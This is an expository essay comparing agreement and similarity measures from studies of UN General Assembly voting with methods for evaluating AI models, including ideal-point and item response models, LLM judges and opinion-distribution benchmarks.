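On roll calls alone, the two powers seem to move apart, although only third countries changed their positions. If c is the share of decisions by consensus, then

$$D_{\text{roll calls}} = \frac{D_{\text{all}}}{1 - c}$$

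Leaving consensus items out of an AI test raises disagreement in the same way.

Within a single year, the formula multiplies every pair's disagreement by the same factor, so the ranking of pairs by similarity would stay the same if every state attended every meeting. But many are absent, and about 89% of the similarity scores that Häge and Hug calculated use fewer resolutions than the Assembly adopted that year.

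Kappa reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the Assembly adopts another 30 resolutions by consensus in the first year, S rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and kappa from 0.05 to 0.28, even though the two powers' disagreements haven't changed. An index that includes consensus decisions depends on how many uncontroversial resolutions other governments put forward.

### How often the world agrees with the United States

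In 1983 the US Congress ordered the State Department to publish how often each country voted with the United States. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Report on Voting Practices At the United Nations 44th General Assembly* (1990) used the department's earlier method, which counted only votes on which both countries voted yes or no. In the session that began in 1989, countries agreed on average with the United States 17.15% of the time and with the Soviet Union 95.07% of the time.

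Base rates explain most of this contrast. The United States voted yes 14 times and no 93 times, while the Soviet Union voted yes 133 times and no once. A country that always voted yes, like the permissive model that accepts every reply, would have agreed with the United States on 14 of 107 votes (13%) and with the Soviet Union on 133 of 134 (99%). The average member state's agreement rate was only about four points away from these figures in each case.

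The U.S. State Department's *General Assembly*, a chapter of its voting report for 2008, gives every country's agreement with the United States twice, once for votes alone and once with consensus resolutions as additional matches:

| | Votes only | Including consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| France | 54.2% | 87.5% |
| Average of all countries | 25.6% | 78.6% |
| North Korea | 9.0% | 72.2% |
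| Egypt | 6.7% | 73.8% |

The first method makes the United States look isolated, while the second makes even North Korea look friendly. The gap between France and Egypt shrinks from 47.5 points to 13.7. North Korea and Egypt also switch order, because the department allows for absences and North Korea missed 19 votes.

The published percentages imply about 192 consensus resolutions, so a country that always voted yes would have scored about 19% by the first method and 75% by the second. The real averages, 25.6% and 78.6%, are again only a few points higher, so neither is much evidence about how far the average government shared American preferences.

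The Heritage Foundation argued against counting consensus decisions, many of which are housekeeping, such as adopting the agenda, or ceremonial, such as praising an international year of peace. Coggins and Morse (2024), in *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated*, argue for counting them. They say the Assembly makes 70% to 80% of its decisions by consensus, and cite resolutions on human rights in North Korea and on the Rohingya in Myanmar. They also warn that the official figures influence foreign policy and even aid.

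The State Department's choices give both sides some support. Häge and Hug found that since 1988 the department has listed certain consensus decisions as important. In many years it listed more consensus decisions than roll calls, but any given roll call was still more likely to be listed than any given consensus decision.

Roll calls also cover subjects unevenly. In its *Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2019*, the State Department says agreement between countries is "highly dependent" on which resolutions come to a vote. About a quarter of the resolutions put to a vote concerned Israel. A country's agreement rate with the United States therefore depends heavily on one conflict, whatever the two governments think about trade or disarmament.

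### Voting and American aid

Alberto Alesina and David Dollar asked in 2000 why some countries receive more aid than others. They found that the United States gives more to countries that vote with it at the UN. Häge and Hug repeated the analysis of American aid with different measures of voting similarity:

| Measure | Consensus decisions | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
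| Share of common votes, original data | Left out | 0.042 | 0.014 | Yes |
| S | Left out | −3.10 | 2.00 | No |
| Kappa | Left out | 0.82 | 1.05 | No |
| S | Included | 1.92 | 1.02 | No |
| Kappa | Included | 3.66 | 1.41 | Yes |

The measures have different scales, so only the signs and precision of the estimates can be compared between rows. When S is calculated from roll calls alone, voting with the United States appears to be associated with less aid, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Of the four new measures, only kappa with consensus decisions included reproduces the original finding.

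The choice of index explains only part of these differences. S is a rescaled share of common votes, so the results in the first two rows should be nearly the same. They have opposite signs because Häge and Hug used a different collection of votes, and perhaps because they treated abstentions differently. It is also hard to choose among the measures by how well they fit the data, since every version of the model explains between 70% and 71% of the variation in aid.

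Häge and Hug's appendix, *Consensus voting and similarity measures in international organisations* (2015), repeats the exercise for combined aid from all donors. Alesina and Dollar had found that countries that voted with Japan received more aid. In the main table of the replication, voting with Japan or the United States has no significant effect by any measure. Häge and Hug conclude that there is very little evidence, "if any", that UN voting affects aid. That seems fair, because one favourable result out of four could easily be luck.

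Fjelstul and colleagues show how much an index's results can depend on which votes it includes. They built a new database from UN records because the one most researchers use has gaps. The new database has 311 recorded votes on single paragraphs of resolutions over about twenty years from the late 1970s, while the older one has 30. The new database also includes 212 failed resolutions, compared with 100 in the older one.

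They then reran a 2011 study by Christopher Kilby, one of the three, which tested whether countries received larger loans from the Asian Development Bank after moving towards the American or the Japanese position at the UN. The effect was significant only for the American position with the old data, and only for the Japanese position with the new data. The new result fits the bank's history better, since its president has always been Japanese. The new data also strengthened the original findings of two other studies that they reran.

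### Hidden dissent and bought votes

Häge and Hug include consensus decisions by treating them as yes votes from every member present. But a government may have stayed silent under pressure or in exchange for a concession elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation made this objection in 1990, noting that a unanimous budget resolution can hide hard bargaining.

Häge and Hug reply that governments also cast recorded yes votes for such reasons, so the two differ only in degree. They add that a researcher who leaves out consensus decisions and treats roll calls as typical is in effect assuming that 20%, 30% or even 40% of states secretly opposed resolutions that nobody challenged. This is a good argument against ignoring consensus decisions, but it doesn't show that each one should count as much as a recorded vote. Nobody can check, because the UN has no record of what governments would have done if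 someone had asked for a vote.

Vote buying can also distort roll calls, and a large literature examines whether countries sell their votes for aid or loans. The Heritage Foundation recommended using aid as leverage after finding that the 50 largest recipients of American aid voted with the United States only 15% of the time. If that policy worked, agreement would rise without any change in what the recipients wanted. It would also undermine studies like Alesina and Dollar's, because a link between votes and aid could mean either that donors reward friends or that they buy votes.

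Including consensus decisions and correcting for chance also do little to account for changes in what the UN votes on. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten designed a statistical model to address this problem, which the next section explains.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Repeated questions distort agreement rates in both UN voting studies and AI evaluation. The U.S. State Department acknowledges in its report for 2024 that earlier editions distorted the results by combining votes on draft paragraphs with votes on the final texts, which counted some disagreements several times. A test with 50 versions of one prompt would also count some disagreements several times.

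Consensus at the UN often follows negotiation and may conceal dissent. In most AI tests, however, people answer separately and have no reason to bargain, so when nearly all of them give the same answer, they probably mean it. An evaluator can therefore rely on consensus items more than a scholar of UN voting can.

Governments vote in public and may face consequences for a vote that offends an ally. A model can't trade its answers for favors in an ordinary test, but its developer may have trained it on similar questions, which can raise agreement much as buying votes does.

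The largest difference is that an AI evaluator controls the questions and a scholar of UN voting does not. Governments decide what the General Assembly votes on, so a researcher who suspects that two governments disagree about fishing rights has to wait for a resolution on fishing. Each resolution also comes up in circumstances that nobody can repeat. An evaluator can draw questions at random from real conversations, reword them, and give the same list to an old and a new version of a model. If the sample has too few questions to which people say no, the evaluator can add more.

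The need for human answers limits how many questions evaluators can use. A model can answer 10,000 new questions in an afternoon, but collecting human answers to them takes far longer.

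## Can preferences be estimated instead of counting matches?

An agreement rate depends on both what two parties prefer and which questions they happened to answer. Ideal-point models are designed to separate these influences. They assign every party and every question a position on a line, such as one from left to right. A computer searches for the positions that make the recorded answers most probable. A party's position is called its ideal point.

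Educational testers use the same method, which they call item response theory, to measure ability. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal brought it to politics in 1985 by inferring lawmakers' positions from recorded votes, according to *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012).

### How the model works

For a party at position x, the probability of answering yes to a question is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(x - c)}}$$

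The threshold c is the position where a party is equally likely to say yes or no. The discrimination b is how sharply the question separates parties on either side of that threshold. If b is negative, parties lower on the line are more likely to say yes. Reward models use the same curve to turn a difference between two scores into a probability.

Take two parties at −1 and 1. The distance between them is always 2, but how often they agree depends on the question:

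| Question | Party at −1 says yes | Party at 1 says yes | They agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy (b = 1, c = −4) | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Contested (b = 1, c = 0) | 27% | 73% | 39% |
| Contested, with high discrimination (b = 3, c = 0) | 5% | 95% | 9% |
| Unrelated to the line (b = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column adds the probability that both say yes to the probability that both say no.

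Easy questions and contested ones are each enough to recover the distance. Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds of a yes:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = b(x - c)$$

Subtracting one party's log-odds from the other's removes the threshold:

$$b(x_2 - c) - b(x_1 - c) = b(x_2 - x_1)$$

On 1,000 easy questions, one party would say yes about 953 times and the other about 993 times. Their log-odds are about 3 and 5, a difference of 2. On 1,000 contested questions, they would say yes about 269 and 731 times. Their log-odds are −1 and 1, again a difference of 2.

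The estimate from the easy questions is much less precise because it depends on only about 54 "no" answers out of 2,000. Its standard error is about 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the contested questions. Consensus questions like these push agreement rates together, but they don't bias the distance. They just add very little information about it.

Nobody knows b and c in advance, so researchers estimate them from the same answers they use to estimate the positions. Roughly, the estimated threshold depends on how many parties say yes, and the estimated discrimination depends on whether those parties also give similar answers to other questions. This requires many parties, because two sets of answers alone can't show how sharply a question divides people.

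The answers also don't determine the line's zero point or scale. For example, adding 5 to every position and every threshold changes none of the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually rescale the positions to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Separating a changed agenda from changed preferences

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) applied this approach to General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2012. It places each state on a line according to its position toward the US-led liberal order.

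Wheeler (2021), in *Aid, Arms or Autocrats*, retells an example of how raw agreement can mislead. Two countries agree on nine of ten votes in one year. The next year, the Assembly votes five times, instead of once, on the one issue that divides them, and they agree on nine of 14 votes. Their agreement rate drops from 90% to 64%, although neither has changed its position on any issue.

UN members can abstain, so the model needs three answers instead of two. Each state has a level of support for a resolution, equal to b times its position plus random noise. It votes yes if this level is above an upper cutpoint, no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. Suppose b is 1, the cutpoints are −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A state at 0 votes yes 31% of the time, abstains 38% and votes no 31%. For a state at 1, the figures are 69%, 24% and 7%. An abstention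 is therefore evidence of a position in the middle, and the width of that middle range differs from one resolution to another.

Each state gets a new position every year, so a change in its votes can have two explanations. Suppose a state with b = 1 votes yes on half of one year's resolutions and on 27% of the next year's. Then x − c has dropped from 0 to −1, either because the state moved down by 1 or because the resolutions became harder to support by 1. If all the other states' yes votes drop in the same way, the votes fit both explanations equally well.

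Bridging items, which are resolutions the Assembly votes on repeatedly in nearly the same words, solve this problem. The researchers assume that each one's discrimination and cutpoint stay the same from vote to vote. If the state still votes yes on half of the repeated resolutions, the new ones must be harder to support. If it votes yes on only 27% of the repeated ones too, its position has changed. The researchers also assume that a state's position is probably close to its position the year before, which keeps a few odd votes from looking like a change of policy.

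An AI developer can do the same when it replaces a test. If the new version keeps 50 old questions, the developer can use them to put the scores of two generations of models on one scale, even if the old model is no longer available.

Bailey and colleagues say their estimates are less sensitive to the UN's agenda than existing measures and better at distinguishing real shifts in foreign policy from noise. They also report that the choice of measure affects conclusions about whether democracies fight each other, as Häge had found with S and kappa. Like Häge, they also argue that their results look plausible, which is weak evidence. The argument about the agenda is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic.

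An ideal point also belongs to a single state, while S and kappa describe a pair. If the similarity between the United States and another country falls, S can't show which of them moved. Wheeler counts this as one of the model's two main advantages. Erik Voeten had already used it in 2004 to study responses to American power. He found that most states had shifted away from the United States, but those with growing respect for civil and political liberties had shifted less. A falling agreement rate would be much weaker evidence of such a shift, since other governments can lower it just by calling votes on more resolutions that Washington dislikes.

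### Objections to ideal points

Placing governments on a single line may be too simple, because two governments can agree about trade and disagree about Israel, and one position has to average over both. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a second dimension. They found a stable one from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, when countries also divided along rich and poor lines. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, two coalitions made up mainly of developing countries, strongly influenced the agenda in those years. Before and after that period, the second dimension was sometimes important but neither stable nor easy to interpret.

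Bailey and Voeten conclude that one dimension is enough for most purposes, but suggest separate estimates for researchers interested in a specific issue, such as human rights or arms control. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it also shows that an agenda can affect ideal points. Bridging items can correct for extra votes on a familiar dispute, but a coalition can still introduce a new kind of dispute.

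*The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* still places lawmakers along one main line but lets a lawmaker's position shift with the subject of the bill. In its example from the US Congress, the standard model got 31 of 408 votes on one bill wrong. Most votes fit the line, and the exceptions may show what a particular lawmaker cares about.

Bridging depends on repeated resolutions keeping their meaning. Brazys and Panke collected votes on such resolutions in *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* and found that states change their answers considerably, though by varying amounts. The model needs those changes to detect movement, but a call for negotiations can mean one thing before a war and another after it. If most states change their votes for that reason, the estimates will show movement even if their preferences stayed the same. Using many bridging items on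 different subjects reduces the risk, since they are unlikely to all change meaning at once and in the same direction.

The model also assumes that each answer becomes steadily more or less likely from one end of the line to the other. One government might reject a disarmament resolution because it goes too far, and another because it doesn't go far enough. Both votes are recorded as "no", which moves the two governments' estimated positions closer together.

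Estimates from recorded votes leave out consensus decisions, as most work with S does, but the omission matters little here. When everyone says yes, the best-fitting threshold is far below every party, so the question barely helps locate them. An ideal-point model would therefore have little basis for moving the United States and the Soviet Union apart in Häge and Hug's invented example.

But the same property limits what an ideal point can mean. Researchers rescale the positions, so a distance of 2 is two standard deviations of whatever the parties disagree about. Bitter enemies could be that far apart, but so could two governments that agree on everything except a few recurring disputes. Ideal points show who is closer to whom, but an evaluator who wants to know how much two parties agree overall still has to look at the consensus items.

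### Language models on a scale of UN votes

In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) applied the method to four AI systems. Each read the full text of 5,555 resolutions that the Assembly adopted on a divided vote between 1946 and 2025, and chose to support, abstain or oppose. Chupilkin prompted them to judge the content and not to assume that they represented any country. Chupilkin then added their 22,220 answers to 841,403 votes by states and estimated the positions of the AI systems and states together.

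The table compares the systems with the five permanent members of the Security Council from 2001 to 2025. S runs from 0 to 1 here because this version squares the differences between votes and doesn't rescale the result to start at −1. The last two columns cover all years and compare support for two groups of resolutions, the 2,104 that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) voted yes, and the remaining 3,451. The last column is recomputed from the published totals.

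| | Ideal point | Nearest by ideal point (distance) | Nearest by S | Support when US opposed | Support for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | −0.17 | Russia (0.25) | China (0.89) | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 | Russia (0.14) | China (0.85) | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | Russia (0.18) | China (0.84) | 65.2% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.79 | France (0.41) | France (0.66) | 36.1% | 38.9% |

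By ideal point, all four systems are farthest from the United States, including the three that American companies developed, with GPT-5 at a distance of 2.41. For three of the four, the choice of measure changes the nearest country. Chupilkin explains that China supports a very large share of adopted resolutions, which raises its S with any system that does the same. The ideal-point model gives more weight to resolutions that more sharply separate countries' positions. By S, GPT-5's closest match in the whole Assembly is Timor-Leste, at 0.98.

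Chupilkin repeated the analysis with the original data and method of Bailey and colleagues, and the nearest countries stayed the same. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the newer data, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 has anything like Russia's preferences.

The last two columns of the table are the reason for doubt. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each supported about the same share of resolutions whether or not the United States opposed them: nearly all for GPT-5, and a little over a third for DeepSeek. Their answers therefore had little to do with the main dispute that the line is supposed to measure. Claude's support, however, was 20 points lower on the resolutions that the United States opposed.

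The ideal-point formula has no term for a party's general tendency to vote yes or no, so that tendency affects the party's position. A party that supported every resolution would still get a position, where the resolutions pulling it one way balance those pulling it the other. DeepSeek opposed 45% of resolutions. Few states vote no that often, and the United States is the best-known example, so DeepSeek's many "no" votes probably moved it toward the Western end, even though the two often opposed different resolutions.

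One remedy is to add a term for the habit. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes a family of models, called many-facet Rasch models, that include how severe each rater is. With a similar term s for a party's readiness to say yes, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b(x - c) + s)}}$$

This works only if b is positive for some questions and negative for others. A higher s makes "yes" more likely on every question, while a higher x makes it more likely on some and less likely on the rest. If every question has the same b, changing x has the same effect as changing s, and no amount of data can separate them. An evaluator therefore needs some questions where "yes" indicates a higher x and others where it indicates a lower x.

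*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) did something similar with the US Congress. The researchers asked 42 language models how they would have voted on 1,221 bills, then used those answers and the votes of 1,327 legislators to place the models and legislators on the same two dimensions. On the first dimension, which captures the ordinary party divide, most models were to the left of the typical Republican. On the second, which the researchers link to civil rights and social justice, most were more liberal than the median Democrat. These models would have looked fairly moderate on the first dimension alone.

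The Congress study told the models to pretend to be members of the House of Representatives, while Chupilkin told them not to represent anybody. Answers given in a role may reflect what a model has learned about politicians more than how it would respond by default.

### Item response models for LLM judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a related model to examine seven LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges gave ratings, such as 1 to 5 for the coherence of a summary. The probability of a rating of at least k is

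$$P(Y \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

This has the same form as the yes-or-no model, with a separate threshold for each step on the rating scale. Here θ is the quality of the response being rated rather than the judge's position. The "items" are four versions of the judge's instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination α and thresholds β.

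The researchers first tested whether a judge is stable enough to compare with people. They measured how much the judge's use of the ratings varied between the four versions, and accepted variation below 10%. They also required at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences between responses. No judge met both standards on every task. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, with variation of 5% or 6%, but not for coherence, where it was 29%. Gemini's variation was at least 100% on every image task.

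An agreement rate measured with only one version of the instructions doesn't show this instability. If a typing error in the instructions changes many of a judge's ratings, some of its matches with people happen only because of the exact wording.

Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with people and found two kinds of disagreement. For the coherence of summaries, the quality estimated from each judge's ratings rose steadily with people's scores, but at a different rate. The researchers call this a calibration mismatch and suggest that rescaling the ratings could partly correct it. For edited images, some judges' quality estimates levelled off or fell as people's scores rose. The researchers call this a validity gap, because the judges may be responding to something other than what people mean by quality. A raw agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement as mismatches, even though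 rescaling would not fix the second.

One of their measures of human alignment, the Wasserstein distance, needs caution. It measures how far the judge's estimates would have to shift, on average, to have the same distribution as the human ones, so it ignores which response got which estimate. If the estimates are spread evenly around zero, a judge that ranks every response in the opposite order from people gets a perfect distance of 0. The lowest published distances, 0.15 to 0.29 for the coherence of chatbot replies, are therefore weak evidence of shared judgments. The correlations between individual ratings are more informative, and they were only 0.2 to 0.5 on text and close to zero on images.

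The study is useful for finding out why a judge and people disagree. It doesn't place judges and people on a common scale of preferences, and it leaves biases such as favouring one's own writing or longer answers to future work.

### Does a question work the same way for a model as for people?

All comparisons of ideal points depend on one condition. A person and a language model at the same position must have the same probability of saying yes to each question. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. In symbols,

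$$P(\text{yes} \mid x, \text{model}) = P(\text{yes} \mid x, \text{person})$$

One of Chupilkin's examples shows how it might fail. In 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. The text calls hunger an outrage, but it also contains disputed provisions on trade, finance and the transfer of technology. A government votes on the whole text and on what it commits the country to. All four AI systems supported the resolution, and Chupilkin suggests they often endorse the broad principle in such texts.

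If so, the same question measures attitudes to an international order in one group and to hunger in the other. Because states cast 97% of the votes in the data, they almost entirely determine each resolution's discrimination and cutpoints. The estimates for the AI systems then use these values, whether or not they fit.

The usual test for this problem looks for differential item functioning, which means that a question works differently in two groups even among members with the same position. It has three steps:

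1. Choose anchor items that plausibly mean the same to both groups.
2. Use the answers to the anchor items to put people and language models on one scale.
3. For each other question, estimate the threshold and discrimination separately in each group, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

A different threshold means one group says yes more readily at every position. A different discrimination means the question divides one group more sharply than the other. Suppose b is 1 and the threshold is 1.14 lower for language models than for people. At a position where half of people say yes, about 76% of models would say yes.

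Shifts of that size occur even in mathematics. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) ran this kind of test on benchmark questions in different languages. An average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, worked differently in another language than in English, as did 32% of those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The mean shift in difficulty on MGSM was 1.14. For flagged questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. These questions have right answers, and the study compared languages rather than people and models. The result is still a warning, because a translated arithmetic problem should be among the easier things to keep constant.

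Surveys of attitudes show something similar. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 27 language models the same 68 survey questions in two languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in the two languages correlated at 0.92 but differed by 2.1 points on one question. If a model's answers depend this much on the language, it isn't clear which set an evaluator should compare with people's answers.

Most tests of invariance between people and language models use personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, three models tended to agree both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers also didn't group into the questionnaire's five traits, as people's answers do. A standard index of consistency still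 looked healthy, so it would not have revealed the problem. In another study, models' answers moved toward what sounds socially desirable as they worked through more questions, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, so a question near the end of such a test doesn't work as it would have at the beginning.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming invariance, but personality questionnaires ask about feelings and habits that a language model may not have. Questions about which of two replies is better might transfer more easily to a model, but only testing them could settle that.

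Running one is difficult because there are so few language models. Estimating a threshold separately for each group takes many independent respondents at different positions, and Chupilkin had four. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times measures its consistency but doesn't produce 1,000 respondents. Some researchers instead have a model play many different people, each with a given age, sex and other traits. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) did this with a 44-item personality questionnaire. Between pairs of models given the same descriptions, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings (the equivalent of discrimination). So even two language models can fail to share a scale, although this approach tests how a model imitates people, not what it prefers.

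The test also can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. If language models say yes more readily to everything, including the anchor items, this will appear in the estimates as a difference in position. Bridging items have the same weakness when the meanings of all the repeated resolutions change together. Anchors therefore need justification from outside the data, such as interviews showing that people read a question as intended, and experiments showing that a model's answer changes when the relevant facts change.

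The remedy for a failure depends on how many questions fail. If only a few do, an evaluator can estimate those questions' thresholds separately for people and models and use the remaining questions to compare positions. If most do, there is no common scale, and a statement like "this model is 0.25 from Russia" has no clear meaning. *Position* draws a similar conclusion about personality, that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in language models, "if it exists at all". Even without a common scale, an evaluator can still compare answers question by question.

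Deleting the questions that fail the test would be a mistake, for the same reason that dropping consensus items would be. If a language model with otherwise ordinary views approved of poisoning a neighbour's dog, the test would probably flag that question, because no position on the line explains the answer. Deleting the question would then make the model look like a typical person.

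## Whose preferences does the model match when people disagree?

An evaluator needs one human answer per question to count matches, and most evaluators use the majority's. Suppose 55% of people prefer reply X and 45% prefer reply Y. A model that always picks X scores 100% against the majority label but matches a randomly chosen person's preference only 55% of the time, which is the most any model can achieve without information about that person.

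If 55% of people prefer X and 45% prefer Y, a model that picks each option at those rates reproduces the split exactly but matches a random person only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). A model that always picks X matches 55% of the time, so an agreement rate gives a higher score to the model that ignores the minority. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found the same conflict in tests of Claude and Gemini. Some prompt changes made the models match individual respondents more often but moved the overall spread of answers further from people's.

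### What a majority label leaves out

In an invented example, three groups answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Group A is 45% of the population, B is 35% and C is 20%, and the members of each group all answer alike. All three groups agree on 50 questions. C stands alone on 30, B on 10 and A on 10. Three models then answer the same questions:

| Model | Majority label | Group A | Group B | Group C | Random person |
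| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the majority | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Sides with A on the 10 questions where A stands alone | 90% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Sides with C on 10 of the 30 questions where C stands alone | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last two models have the same score against the majority label, but one agrees with A far more than with C, while the other agrees equally with all three groups. Even the model with a perfect score disagrees with C on 30 questions.

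When annotators disagree, they may hold different values, or one may have misread the item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that were each labelled for hate speech by three people. Its results suggest that training on majority labels makes a classifier overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. But three labels per post are too few to tell whether an annotator applied a stricter standard or made a mistake. The study extends its overconfidence finding to reward models only as a hypothesis.

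### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Evaluators can compare the share of people who choose each option with the probability that the model gives it, which avoids relying on the majority label. Two datasets made this approach popular. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions from American polls and answers from 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from international surveys.

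OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For N ordered options, it adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares F and G:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}, \qquad W = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} |F_k - G_k|$$

GlobalOpinionQA uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two. *CultureBank* (2024), which reuses the dataset, writes out the formula:

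$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The logarithm here has base 2, so that the result runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust scientists, and 40% answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". The cumulative shares are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. A model that spreads its answers evenly has 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so W is 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50 and the similarity is 1 − 0.50/3 = 0.83. The table compares it with two models that always give the same answer:

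| Model's answers | Agreement with a random person | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "a great deal" | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Each measure ranks the models differently. The model that guesses evenly ranks last on agreement but first on both kinds of similarity, even though its answers don't depend on the question.

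These scores therefore depend on the items too. If people's answers are spread out, a model that gives every option equal probability gets a high score. On the Wasserstein measure, that model scores at least 0.5 whatever people answer. If 95% of every group says yes, a model that always says yes scores 0.95 with every group.

Items that most people agree on also push these scores closer together, as they do with agreement rates. Evaluators can make the scores easier to interpret by also reporting the score for a guess spread equally across the answers, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does when comparing language models with survey respondents.

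### What the 2023 studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine language models, all long outdated. Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer in opinion to the general population than any model was. The gap between most models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, but its similarity to liberals was only 0.72, compared with 0.80 for ada, a small model without that training. Text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Its lower score is good evidence that it didn't reproduce the variety of liberal opinion, but weak evidence that ada's answers were more liberal. Ada may have scored well partly by spreading its probability across the options.

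Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the United States, 41% of people chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

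Asking the model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers closer to that country's on average, but sometimes produced a stereotype. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

### What studies of newer models find

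According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), language models tend to concentrate their probability on one or two options when they answer survey questions. If researchers instead ask a model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, its estimates are closer to the real shares. A model can thus predict that 45% of people prefer Y and still answer X every time. An evaluator has to say whether the score describes the model's own answers or its estimates of what people would choose.

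Newer models can also differ from people in a consistent direction. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) had models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, play survey respondents with different personal characteristics and rate possible motives. The simulated respondents gave too little weight to malicious motives and too much to virtuous ones. A test mostly about kindness and cruelty would probably expose this difference more than one about taxes.

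The groups a model resembles most seem to depend on the type of model and the task. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied OpinionQA to reward models and found them closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The order of the groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. By contrast, Santurkar and colleagues found that the language models OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The measure could explain part of this difference, because a group whose answers are more evenly spread will look close to any model with evenly spread scores.

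*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with human annotators on judgments about offensive content. When the researchers built each model's profile from three other datasets, the profiles were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When they used the annotators' own dataset instead, the closest groups varied from model to model. So even a pattern that is stable across models may depend on which items the researchers used to build the profiles.

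A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still misrepresent the population. Suppose half of people support both stricter gun laws and higher taxes, and the other half oppose both. A model that chooses each answer independently with equal probability matches both distributions. But half of its simulated people support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the real population does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also compares the correlations between answers to different questions.

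### Agreement by group in reward models

Evaluators can also calculate an ordinary agreement rate for each group. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, did this for nine reward models using PRISM, whose participants scored several responses to their own prompts. The researchers turned these scores into pairwise choices and counted how often each reward model preferred the same response as the user. They then subtracted the lowest group's rate from the highest:

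| Groups defined by | Gap between highest and lowest group, across nine reward models |
| --- | --- |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
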